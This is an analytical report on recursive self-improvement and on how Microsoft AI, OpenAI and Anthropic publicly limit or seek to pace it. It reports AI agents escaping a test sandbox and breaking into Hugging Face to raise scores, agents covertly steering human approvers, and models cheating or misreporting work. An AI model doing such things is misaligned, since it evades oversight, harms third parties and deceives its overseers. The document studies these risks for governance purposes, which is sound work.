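# AI developers who publicly reject unbounded recursive self-improvement

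## What recursive self-improvement is, and what a developer can reject in it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are in turn better at building their successors. Some frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, have said publicly that they do not want systems that improve themselves without limit or human control. Microsoft AI, for example, proposes "humanist superintelligence", its name for very capable AI that stays limited, controllable and subordinate to people. Other frontier developers say that self-improvement may call for a slowdown or an international agreement. Whether any of these positions constrains a company depends first on exactly what the company has rejected.

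The idea goes back to the mathematician Irving John Good in 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that outperformed people at every such activity would design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement".

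People now use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) complain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The loosest definition covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes nearly all technologies. The strictest, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, requires an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. The word "self" is also misleading because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the feedback can run through a combination of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, and no single program has to rewrite its own code.

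### One lab, three arrangements

Suppose a lab wants to train its next model with less computing power. Someone proposes an experiment, perhaps to test whether the model would learn as much from less data if the data came in a different order. Someone writes the code. Running the experiment means training two small models, one the old way and one the new, and comparing their scores. Someone then judges whether the difference is real or noise, and whether it will hold at a thousand times the scale. If the change passes, the lab builds it into the training of its next full-size model. Finally, someone approves the new model for use. The process becomes recursive once that model works on the next experiment.

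When people are involved at every step, a researcher comes up with an idea, writes the code, monitors the runs and discusses the results with colleagues, and a manager signs off. The current model may help with an occasional snippet of code.

In human-directed research automation, a researcher writes one instruction, such as to cut training cost by a fifth without lowering scores on a given set of tests. Agents, which are AI models that run programs and act over many steps, propose three hundred variations, write the code, run small trainings and pass the results to other agents to check for mistakes. The next morning, the researcher reads a ranked list of five variations. People choose one, approve the large training run and later decide whether to deploy the new model.

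In a closed loop, AI agents decide for themselves whether to work on cost or something else. They choose the tests that define success, start the large training run, check the result and replace themselves with the new model. A researcher may read a summary afterwards, but no step waits for a human decision.

In April 2026, Anthropic published a real example of the middle arrangement, in which people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and AI agents designed every experiment. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A team of agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing power. Anthropic adds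 that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers by who validates an improvement: a person who reviews each change, a person who audits outcomes while an automatic signal does the scoring, or nobody. Nearly all the published work has a human auditor. That count may miss the most advanced work, because work inside the leading labs is visible only if the labs publish it.

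A lab can also cross between the last two arrangements more easily than its organisation chart suggests. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety research group Apollo Research, divides AI research into setting direction, executing the work, reviewing it and authorising consequential decisions. It warns that averages can hide a closed loop, because people may have some hand in most of a lab's work while AI leads every task in one line of research. Human approval can also stop being a real check. In a trial the report cites, people whose AI agent had a covert assignment to favour one option picked that option 86% of the time. A lab that keeps people only at the approval step could drift close to a closed loop without anyone deciding to build one.

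By late 2026 the leading labs were in the human-directed arrangement. Pistillo and colleagues judge that agents do nearly all the execution and most of the review, while people still set the broad direction and senior staff make the go/no-go decisions. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, among others, reports that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from tasks that take experts seconds in 2023. Today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misreport their work. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus on whether more automation would speed up progress or let it plateau, and doubted that new data would resolve the dispute.

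### When the loop speeds up

Good thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably". It might not, because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Cunningham and colleagues work out what it would take. Their starting point is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a lab needs less computing power to reach a given level of capability. Three numbers matter:

- *a*: the percentage change in the flow of new algorithmic improvements when efficiency rises by 1% and AI capability stays put;
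- *b*: the percentage change in that flow when AI capability rises by 1%;
- *c*: the percentage change in AI capability when efficiency rises by 1%.

With the number of researchers and the supply of computing power fixed, algorithmic progress accelerates by itself when

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

Every industry has the first term, *a*, and in farming or semiconductors it is well below 1. AI adds the product *b* × *c*. With the invented values *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.5, the sum is 0.9 and the growth rate falls over time. If *b* rises to 1.2, the sum is 1.1 and each gain brings the next one sooner.

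Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration puts present systems below the threshold for acceleration. To reach it, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, and that it is rising. Chan and colleagues consider a later stage, when AI does all the research. The historical estimates they use suggest that progress would then accelerate, with its pace increasing tenfold in about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it. A shortage of computing power might. If experiments need ever more computing power as models grow, a software-only explosion looks impossible on the limited data available, but nobody yet knows whether experiments do need it.

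A company can rule out a closed loop without ruling out an intelligence explosion, because the inequality holds the number of researchers fixed but doesn't require it to be zero. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise treats human researchers as part of the improving system, which can feed its gains back efficiently even when they play a substantial part. So people could set every goal and approve every model, and progress could still become too fast for anyone to keep up with.

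### Five things a developer may be rejecting

The broadest thing a developer could reject is any use of AI to build AI, but no frontier developer could do so without giving up the way it now works. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, calls this practice "weak recursion" and compares it to smiths using iron to make more iron. It also argues that every frontier company's safety plan relies on AI to monitor agents and to help with alignment research, the work of making an AI system's aims match what people intend. On that view, a blanket refusal would also take away safety tools.

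A developer who rejects only closed loops rejects much less. The same author uses "strong recursion" for a technology that can plan and execute the development of its successor by itself, says this has never happened, and wants laws to keep people in control. The post also defends research automation, which is consistent with opposing closed loops because people can automate the work and still make the decisions.

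A developer can also reject improvement without a capability limit. "Unbounded" can also mean without a limit on autonomy or on the number of improvement cycles, so a developer that uses the word should specify which it means. A capability limit sets the level at which improvement stops, whoever is running the process. A lab could keep people involved at every step and still raise capability indefinitely, or it could let agents run a closed loop on kernel tuning, which makes code run faster on AI chips, and stop at a set target. Pistillo and colleagues contrast kernel tuning with an automated researcher that could shape how its successor is trained and tested. A capability limit is far harder to maintain with such a researcher. Chen and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the test used to measure improvement, because improvement against a fixed outside test tends to converge, whereas a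 system that can also change the test has no fixed standard to constrain it.

Some developers may object to a general system but accept one that is superhuman in a single domain, such as medicine, and ordinary elsewhere. Chan and colleagues think that narrow superhuman ability could arrive long before general superhuman ability and give society more time. But AI research is also a domain, and in Cunningham and colleagues' model the self-improvement loop needs only the ability to find better algorithms, so it could run fast while broader abilities lag. A promise to build only specialised systems therefore does not rule out RSI unless it excludes systems that specialise in AI research.

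The last thing a developer can reject is improvement that runs faster than safety work. A company can meet this objection by slowing capability research or by speeding up safety research. Chan and colleagues list caps on how far capability may rise in a given period among the options for governments. If a company instead speeds up safety research with the same agents that speed up everything else, the objection becomes an argument for more automation. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could accelerate safety research, but they warn that people who do less of the research lose the expertise to notice when it goes wrong. That seems a good reason to distrust automated safety research when a company offers it without also slowing capability research.

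So a company can condemn closed loops while automating its research month by month without being hypocritical. But the position is hard to keep, because human decisions limit how fast research can go. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that can't be sped up cap its overall speed. If human decisions take up 10% of a research cycle, infinitely fast agents can make the cycle at most ten times faster. If they take up 1%, the cap is a hundred times. The better the agents get, the more speed a company gives up by keeping each remaining human decision. Pistillo and colleagues expect, based on these incentives, that companies will eventually hand over those decisions too. A company that wanted to prove them wrong would need a rule it would keep under that pressure.

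### Five tests of a public rejection

A speaker can be entirely sincere and still promise nothing. Five questions help to separate a commitment from a sentiment.

1. Does the statement name a forbidden act? "We reject uncontrolled self-improvement" rules out nothing that an employee could point to. "No AI system will authorise the training of its successor" does. Pistillo and colleagues suggest other decisions that a company could reserve for people, such as deploying a model internally or weakening the oversight of agents. A statement that names no act will struggle with the other four questions, because it leaves nothing to trigger, decide, pay for or check.

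2. Is there a measurable trigger? A promise to act "if" or "when" something happens needs an event that people can observe. A line of research in which AI leads every task would qualify, and so might a stated rise in research productivity. The start of an intelligence explosion would not, given CSET's warning that such scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

3. Who decides? There should be a person or body with the power to stop the work, and the judgement has to be theirs in practice. Pistillo and colleagues propose a direct check: slip flawed AI proposals into the queue and count how many the human approvers override. Anthropic says something similar of a pause, which in its view must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

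4. What does it cost the speaker? Forswearing a closed loop that nobody can yet build is free. The bill comes later, when agents sit idle waiting for a person, or when the company holds back a model that a rival would release.

5. Can an outsider check? A company's own progress report does not count, and an outside report counts only as far as the company lets the evidence out. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, assessed research acceleration at Anthropic in autumn 2026. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, on the ground that it might help competitors.

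## Microsoft AI's statements on humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, has spoken publicly for more than a year about the kind of AI he refuses to build. He co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and later ran a startup called Inflection AI. His division now trains Microsoft's own models, called MAI. On 6 November 2025 he announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, a new group within the division that he leads, and published a post about what the team would and would not pursue. His later statements mostly rework that post.

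### The post of November 2025

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human performance at every task. He expects such a system to be able to learn how to learn, and therefore to keep improving. He rejects an "unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy" and proposes humanist superintelligence instead, which is AI that works on particular problems, tends to specialise and stays within limits.

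Suleyman presents self-improvement as a reason for worry in the post. He distinguishes containment, or limiting what a system can do, from alignment, which he describes as making it "care" enough about people not to harm them. He argues that if a system can continuously improve itself, people will have to contain and align it constantly and forever, since a successful check covers only the version tested. Every lab, start-up and government would have to take part. He says no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer to how anyone could guarantee that this works.

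Suleyman concludes that, until somebody has an answer, people need to understand all the paths open to them, both towards superintelligence and away from it. He never uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement". He names no level of capability at which Microsoft would stop and no event that would make it pause. He asks how certain developers can be that they won't lose control, and who gets to make that assessment, but he answers neither question.

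Suleyman's proposal relies mostly on specialisation for safety. He argues that a series of focused systems poses less severe alignment and containment problems than one system that tries to beat humans at everything. He even says that humanist superintelligence will serve people's interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research". That is believable for his main example, Microsoft's medical diagnosis system MAI-DxO. It solved 85% of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Case Challenges, difficult cases that human doctors solve about 20% of the time at best, and a system that only diagnoses patients seems unlikely to escape human control.

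Suleyman's other examples are much less narrow. One is a companion that helps everybody learn, act and be productive, which comes close to describing a general assistant. Another is AI for clean energy, which he says would help to invent materials, batteries, industrial processes and eventually fusion power. Even MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, a program that directs other AI models, and those models can be as general as any rival's. Suleyman also does not exclude systems that specialise in AI research, the one speciality that a self-improvement loop needs.

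He writes that less safe versions of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely, creating a collective action problem in which each company gains by cutting corners even though all of them would be better off if none did. He proposes that companies and governments coordinate. For now, Microsoft's contribution is to be open about its vision and to say that it isn't building superintelligence "at any cost, with no limits". The post ends with a recruitment pitch that mentions the team's new computing cluster.

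### "We are also pursuing RSI"

The post does not use the phrase "recursive self-improvement," but Suleyman used it in an interview the same day. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* raises the risk that Microsoft's approach will cost more, or work less efficiently, than approaches with fewer safeguards. Suleyman agreed that this was difficult to manage. One of the hard decisions is when and how to let AI systems learn on their own. He said performance gains will come from recursive self-improvement, "and we are also pursuing RSI ..."

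Whether Suleyman's remark about recursive self-improvement (RSI) contradicts the post depends on which kind he meant. If he meant human-directed research automation, Microsoft can pursue it and still reject a system without limits. If he meant RSI in Anthropic's strict sense, which requires full autonomy, Microsoft would be pursuing what the post rejects. He far more likely meant research automation, because he had just published an essay against autonomous entities and was unlikely to announce one to a reporter that afternoon. Suleyman also told Axios that he and his colleagues are accelerationists, people who want technology to advance as fast as possible, but that progress "can't be subject to no constraints".

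So he wants self-improvement and rejects only the unbounded kind. His position then depends on where the bound is, which he doesn't specify in either the post or the interview.

Some readers nevertheless believed that Microsoft had ruled out all self-improvement. Briefly's *Microsoft's superintelligence plan puts people first* carries a press summary that attributes three rules to Suleyman. Under these rules, a superintelligence may not be fully autonomous, improve itself or choose its own goals. The summary credits the rules to an interview with Semafor and compares them with Asimov's three laws of robotics. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), the Semafor article on that interview, has no such list and no mention of self-improvement. Suleyman may have said something similar in conversation, but the article doesn't support the claim, and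 what he told Axios contradicts it.

Mustafa Suleyman told Semafor that developers will have to give up some capability to keep people in control, which he called a very tough trade-off. For example, the article says people need to be able to control models in language that they understand. Today's models convert words into vectors, which are columns of numbers, and compute with those. Two AI agents that exchanged vectors directly might share more information, faster, than they could in English, but human supervisors couldn't read the exchange. Requiring agents to use readable language could therefore make them less capable. Engineers can check whether a system follows that rule, but they have no way to check whether its self-improvement is "unbounded".

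### Conditions for stopping

Later that year Suleyman came closer to a disavowal. *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), his essay for the commentary site Project Syndicate, contrasts domain-specific superintelligence with a system that can "endlessly improve and run away with itself" in pursuit of whatever purpose it might eventually arrive at. This description combines unlimited cycles of improvement with unlimited autonomy, and Suleyman rejects them together. He doesn't say what he thinks of a system that improves itself through fifty rounds towards a goal people gave it, which is roughly what a lab with good research agents would want to build.

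The essay's wording on autonomy is also more emphatic than the post's, but it covers less. In the post he rejects "high degrees of autonomy", while in the essay he says to avoid "at all costs" an unbounded entity with "total autonomy". An agent that runs experiments for a month without supervision and then reports to a manager has a high degree of autonomy but not total autonomy. Microsoft ought to be wary of such an agent by the post's standard, but could use it by the essay's.

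Neither text contains a promise to halt development, but Suleyman soon said Microsoft would stop work on systems that might go rogue, according to the headline of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. This goes beyond the post because it commits Microsoft itself, not just the industry. How much it commits Microsoft to depends on the meaning of "potential". Any sufficiently capable model might go rogue, so on a strict reading Microsoft would have to halt all frontier work, while on a lenient one it could continue until a model had misbehaved. The strict reading is hard to believe because the same article quotes Suleyman as saying that Microsoft "needs to be self-sufficient in AI" and must therefore train frontier models of all sizes.

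The Microsoft AI chief's most specific condition for stopping AI development concerns a separate subject, AI consciousness. Business Today's *‘Stop AI development if….”: Microsoft AI chief warns against machines gaining consciousness* describes a 2026 post in which he wrote that he had seen no evidence that any AI is conscious. If consciousness began to emerge in training, he would call for everyone to stop AI development until developers could design it out. He also wants anyone who finds evidence of consciousness to disclose it publicly at once, so that society can decide what to do.

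Unlike his remarks on self-improvement, this statement includes an event that triggers the stop, a condition that ends it, and a duty to tell outsiders. It would still be hard to apply, since researchers have no agreed test for consciousness, and calling for everyone to stop is different from stopping. A similar sentence about self-improvement would have been easier to write, because a company can directly observe whether an AI system chose the research goal or approved the training run.

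### The draft Code of Conduct

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. The 37-page document is intended to guide model development in 2027 and beyond (Revell 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models.

The document drew its urgency from a failure of control in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a swarm of agents inside a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from the outside world. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Never resist correction, shutdown'*, the agents found a flaw in an internal service for downloading approved software and used it to reach the open internet. They guessed that the AI platform Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and broke into its systems to improve their scores.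 Suleyman called the incident "a warning shot". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called for a slower pace of development days before the Code came out.

The main control requirements, as Hindustan Times (relaying Reuters), The Straits Times' *Microsoft joins AI firms calling for caution with cutting-edge models* (carrying a Bloomberg report) and InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describe them, are these:

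- Models must never resist correction or shutdown.
- Models must communicate only in ways that people can understand. This covers their chain of thought, the written working that a model produces before it answers, as well as their messages to other agents.
- A model that can't finish a task without breaking a rule must abandon the task, and any breach of the Code counts as a failure.
- Nobody should engineer a model to escape human control or to deceive users.
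- Models must remain subordinate to humanity, and they should have no legal personhood or rights.

The rule about abandoning tasks bears most directly on the Hugging Face break-in. In training, developers reward a model for finishing a task, and an agent that finishes by cheating may earn the same reward as an honest one. If developers score every breach as a failure, however good the result, an agent that leaves its sandbox to find the answers earns nothing, and one that reports that it is stuck does better. The readable-language rule also gives a supervisor a chance to notice the plan before the agents carry it out. Suleyman described the idea behind this rule to Semafor ten months earlier.

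InfoCom reports that Microsoft has not used the Code to train its current models. Microsoft invited public comments for six weeks, on questions such as how a model should treat someone in a sensitive state, and Suleyman told Reuters that "after that, it's going to be used to train the models that we build". The comment period ended in late October, and a later TechRadar article, *An unreleased AI tackled a 150-year-old math problem*, still calls the Code a draft.

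Microsoft has also begun to build tests for humanist superintelligence. The first version covers 15 basic behaviours, from transparency to support for human autonomy, and breaks each into smaller features that a grader can score. In one scenario, a user tells a system to stop partway through a file transfer. The system should stop without deciding on its own to reverse the steps it has completed. A system that responds to "stop" by tidying up as it sees fit is still acting, which could do real damage in a long training run.

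The examples in the appendix are conversations generated by MAI-Thinking-1, one of Microsoft's own models. A model that answers correctly in a conversation about stopping might still behave differently ten hours into an engineering job. The method is also a modest example of AI helping to build AI, since the company will use one model's output to judge later models. This is fine as long as people check the examples, but it shows that the practice is already ordinary inside a company that is worried about losing control.

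### Does the Code limit Microsoft or only its models?

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) announced the draft and calls it, in the subtitle, a "Code of Conduct for MAI Models". The press accounts describe rules for how a model should behave and, in a few places, for how developers should design it. None reports a rule about how much of its own AI research Microsoft may hand over to AI.

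An AI agent could follow the Code perfectly and still do AI research without human decisions. It could write its reasoning in plain English, stop when anybody tells it to and give up on a task before breaking a rule. Microsoft could let this agent choose research goals, run the experiments and approve the next model, with no human decision at any step. The agent would never have resisted correction, because nobody would have tried to correct it. Rules about obedience protect people who give orders, but they don't require anyone to give them.

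InfoCom reports that Microsoft's systems must be subject to meaningful human oversight and control. This provision might go further than the others, since a closed loop would seem to violate it if "meaningful" implies that a person makes the important decisions. It might also mean only that a person could step in. The readable-language rule is ambiguous in the same way, because its purpose is to let researchers "or automated systems" monitor what models are doing. If the monitor is another AI model, people at most oversee the monitor. Microsoft could settle the matter by stating, for instance, that a named employee must authorise every large training run after seeing the evidence.

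In the Code, as quoted by The Straits Times, Microsoft "rejects the race to produce an all-purpose superintelligence" that could evade its safeguards, "even if that means compromising on ultimate generality, autonomy or capability". This is the clearest acceptance of a tradeoff in Microsoft's statements. However, it describes the company's general direction, and an employee couldn't use it to decide whether a particular training run may go ahead. A lab could also comply with its wording while improving its systems quickly and indefinitely, as long as it remained sure that none of them would evade the safeguards.

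Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* reports that the Code will apply to Microsoft's in-house MAI models, which the company offers as an alternative to the OpenAI technology it has relied on for years. By that description, the Code doesn't govern the OpenAI models that Microsoft uses and sells.

### From containment to "we should not build it"

Suleyman consistently argues that developers should limit what a system can do before they trust it to behave, a position TechRadar says he has long advocated. This approach makes particular sense for self-improving systems. A lab can contain a research agent by cutting off its internet access, capping its computing budget or withholding permission to start a large run, and those limits can stay in place when a new model replaces the old one. However, the lab has to check alignment again for each new model, because its aims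 might differ from its predecessor's.

Containment is weakened because a better model is also better at finding gaps in its limits. OpenAI believed that it had contained its agents in July 2026. If a loop keeps producing more capable systems, the limits have to improve just as fast, which is close to the endless work of containment that Suleyman described in his first post. Containment therefore gives a lab time, and how the lab uses that time matters more than the containment itself.

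By late 2026 he was talking more about alignment. TechRadar reports that he called safety and alignment "the only thing that matters" while Microsoft kept investing in more capable AI. In another interview with Axios on 30 November, he said that AI companies should stop developing models they can't reliably control and that "if we can't align it we should not build it", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026).

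This is Suleyman's strictest statement, and it is in tension with his earlier argument. In November 2025 he wrote that nobody he had met could explain how to guarantee the safety of a system that keeps improving itself. If nobody can align such a system, and nobody should build what they can't align, then nobody should build one yet. He would probably accept that conclusion for the all-purpose superintelligence he rejects.

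The condition is much harder to accept for ordinary frontier models, which Microsoft is trying hard to build. If today's best systems count as aligned enough despite the misbehaviour that Chan and colleagues report, the condition is lenient. If they don't, Microsoft should already have stopped. The principle is sound, but it needs a numerical threshold, or at least a description of a model that would fail it.

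### The commercial reading

A sceptic could argue that Microsoft's position reflects its late start rather than concern for safety, since a company loses little by declining a race it can't yet win. Until 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across all tasks. After the two companies renegotiated, Suleyman told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft was now "free to pursue our own superintelligence". He expected to wait "a good year or two" for the new team's first frontier models, and acknowledged that it would take several years before Microsoft was fully on that path. The Straits Times gives his target for state-of-the-art models as 2027.

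Microsoft also had to reassure its customers. Albergotti points out that these are mostly businesses, which struggle to use unpredictable models because a person has to watch over any important task. In his view they don't want superintelligence and would settle for average intelligence with superhuman reliability. On this reading, "humanist" superintelligence describes a product for those customers. In November 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced an AI Transparency Initiative with more than 40 organisations, including KPMG, Mastercard and Volvo Cars, to develop open standards for the security and oversight of AI agents. The company says the work will help businesses use more autonomous agents with confidence.

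Under the new deal, Microsoft continued to get early access to OpenAI's best models, according to Fortune. This lets it be somewhat cautious in its own lab and still benefit from OpenAI's faster, less restricted development.

However, Suleyman held these views before they were useful to Microsoft. Albergotti, who also sets out the business explanation for them, thinks Suleyman's concern is genuine and notes that he was talking about it long before ChatGPT made the subject popular. Suleyman has also said repeatedly that he would accept less capable systems in exchange for control, which is an odd message from a late entrant trying to recruit engineers.

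A commercial motive can make a safety promise more durable, since a company that sells reliability will lose money if its products ignore their users. But this incentive covers only how products behave. Customers can see whether an agent deletes the wrong files, but not whether an AI system or a person decided to start the training run that produced it, and they have no reason to care as long as the product works. If, as Suleyman says, performance gains will come from RSI, customers will reward the company that pursues it harder. Microsoft's business therefore supports most of the Code of Conduct but works against limits on self-improvement, the part of Suleyman's position with the least written support.

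### How the statements fare against the five tests

The first three tests are whether a statement specifies a forbidden act, a measurable trigger and who has the power to decide. Suleyman's statements meet these tests better on some subjects than on others.

| Statement | Forbidden act | Trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman's post, November 2025 | None; he rejects a type of system | None | He asks the question and leaves it open |
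| Suleyman's Project Syndicate essay, 2025 | Building an unbounded entity with total autonomy | None | Not stated |
| Post on consciousness, 2026, in Business Today | None for Microsoft alone; he would call on everyone to stop | Consciousness emerging in training, with no agreed test | Society, after public disclosure |
| Draft Code, September 2026, in Hindustan Times | For models: resisting correction or shutdown, and communication that people can't understand | Any breach | Whoever is supervising the model |
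| Axios interview, November 2026, in The News International | Building models that developers can't align | Failure to align, with no measure | Not stated |

The draft Code is the only entry that describes acts an engineer could check, and those are acts by models. The company-level statements become firmer over the year, moving from rejecting a type of system to saying that developers shouldn't build it. However, none of them specifies a condition that would trigger action or gives a person or a board the authority to stop a run. Granting that authority would be the natural next step for a company serious about its position, and Suleyman, who runs the division, could propose it.

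Microsoft has so far promised to make sacrifices but has not made them. None of these statements obliges it to withhold a model, and the Code will start to shape training only in 2027, the year in which Microsoft hopes to reach the frontier. That year will be a fair test of its commitment, because requiring agents to communicate readably may slow its research, and penalising rule-breaking may lower its benchmark scores just when investors and customers are comparing them with OpenAI's. If Microsoft keeps the rules in place then, the sceptical reading will be much weaker. Dropping the word "draft" would be an earlier but smaller signal.

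Outsiders can't check much yet because Microsoft runs the Code's evaluations itself, although it has published a method that others can criticise. It tracks its models' ability to do AI research separately, under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). Suleyman's appeals for coordination are more promising. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) reports his view that coordination between the labs would mean telling third parties how capable their models are. That would be a real concession from companies that treat such information as a trade secret. To test a rejection of unbounded self-improvement, though, the third parties would also need to know who inside each lab sets the research goals and who approves the next model.

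## Statements by OpenAI, Anthropic and others that self-improvement may require slowing down

On 6 November 2025, the day Suleyman published his post on humanist superintelligence, OpenAI published its own view of AI's future. Unlike Suleyman, OpenAI did not rule out any kind of system, but it raised the possibility that the whole field might have to slow down as self-improvement came closer. Most other frontier developers that have spoken on the subject take a similar position. They keep automating their research, warn that this could become dangerous, and ask others, usually governments, to provide a way of slowing it.

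### Asking for the option to slow down

In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI wrote that empirical safety research can help with "global decisions", such as whether the whole field should slow development as it gets closer to systems capable of recursive self-improvement. It didn't say how close the field would have to be before slowing down, or who would decide.

OpenAI was more specific about who should prepare. It wanted the frontier labs to agree on shared safety principles and ways to reduce racing. It expected typical regulation to achieve little if superintelligence arrived faster than society could adapt, and it proposed working with government agencies in several countries on problems including self-improving AI. Its only absolute rule was that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without being able to align and control it. That rule does little to limit recursive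 self-improvement, because a lab could run a self-improvement loop for months without deploying anything.

In December 2025 OpenAI described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). A company can address that concern by publishing more, without slowing down.

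Anthropic took a firmer position in *When AI builds itself*, which it published on 4 June 2026, according to Scientific American. It argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development so that society and alignment research could keep up. Anthropic wanted labs and governments to create a way to do this before they had to decide whether to use it, but it wasn't yet asking anyone to slow down.

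Anthropic argued that a slowdown has to be mutual, because one that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check that the others had stopped. Checking is hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a lab that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but thought this would mostly change which lab was ahead.

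Anthropic said that if there were a way to check compliance, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It considered such checks possible but very difficult. It compared the task to arms control, and noted that the inspection regimes behind treaties such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty took decades to build. "We don't have that long," it added. Anthropic offered to help through research by its Anthropic Institute and through talks with policymakers and rival companies, and said it would publish the results of those talks.

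In June, Anthropic described full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, as one of three plausible futures, and did not disavow it. It was unsure whether alignment would hold in that future. The models might solve alignment problems that people couldn't, or small flaws might grow from one generation to the next until people lost control. Anthropic thought the most likely future was human-directed research automation, in which people still set directions and judge results.

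Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not consider Anthropic's post a genuine call to slow down, according to Tom's Hardware. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Outlook Business that Anthropic wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take", and linked this to its coming stock market listing. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump, complained that Anthropic warns that RSI could end humanity, races ahead anyway, and wants the government to save people from Anthropic.

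Sacks's complaint is funny but a weak argument, because a company that believes pausing alone would only give rivals the lead can consistently ask a government to bind everybody, itself included. But a company could use the same reasoning to justify racing at any level of danger, since there will always be a rival who might carry on. Marcus's suspicion is harder to answer, because no one can refute it until somebody builds a means of checking or Anthropic slows down without one.

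That same month, according to The Decoder, Amodei called for a law requiring outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that could speed up those other risks. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a dangerous model. He compared this to the American aviation regulator, which inspects aircraft before they carry passengers. The comparison suits a product better than a research agent, which does its work before the company has anything to sell.

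### The staff letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of competing AI labs published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatories. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the tools are for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary.

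The signatories included people who run AI research, such as Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* lists Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and its co-founders Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Ben Mann. Willison also names Amodei, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. These people could slow a good deal of AI research themselves if they all agreed to, but they asked the US government for help because, as Willison summarises their concern, they work under intense competitive pressure.

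The letter commits no company to anything, but OpenAI endorsed it as a company in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. OpenAI believed that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate frontier development so much that the world would need to pace it. It hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, alongside other labs and the open-source community. Saying that the need might arise is firmer than OpenAI's November 2025 wording, which only asked whether it would. OpenAI still gave no figure for how much acceleration would make pacing necessary.

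Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar statement on a podcast after the Hugging Face break-in. "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", he said, so that society has time "to harden" around new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman was worried about whether society could defend itself against the models, while the letter's signatories were worried about AI speeding up its own development. A government could address his concern, but not theirs, by delaying releases until banks and hospitals had patched their software.

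The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level. The signatories used the word "pace" without specifying a capability level or a jurisdiction, although "international" suggests an answer for the jurisdiction. The AI Futures Project thinks it may be better to begin with regulation inside the United States.

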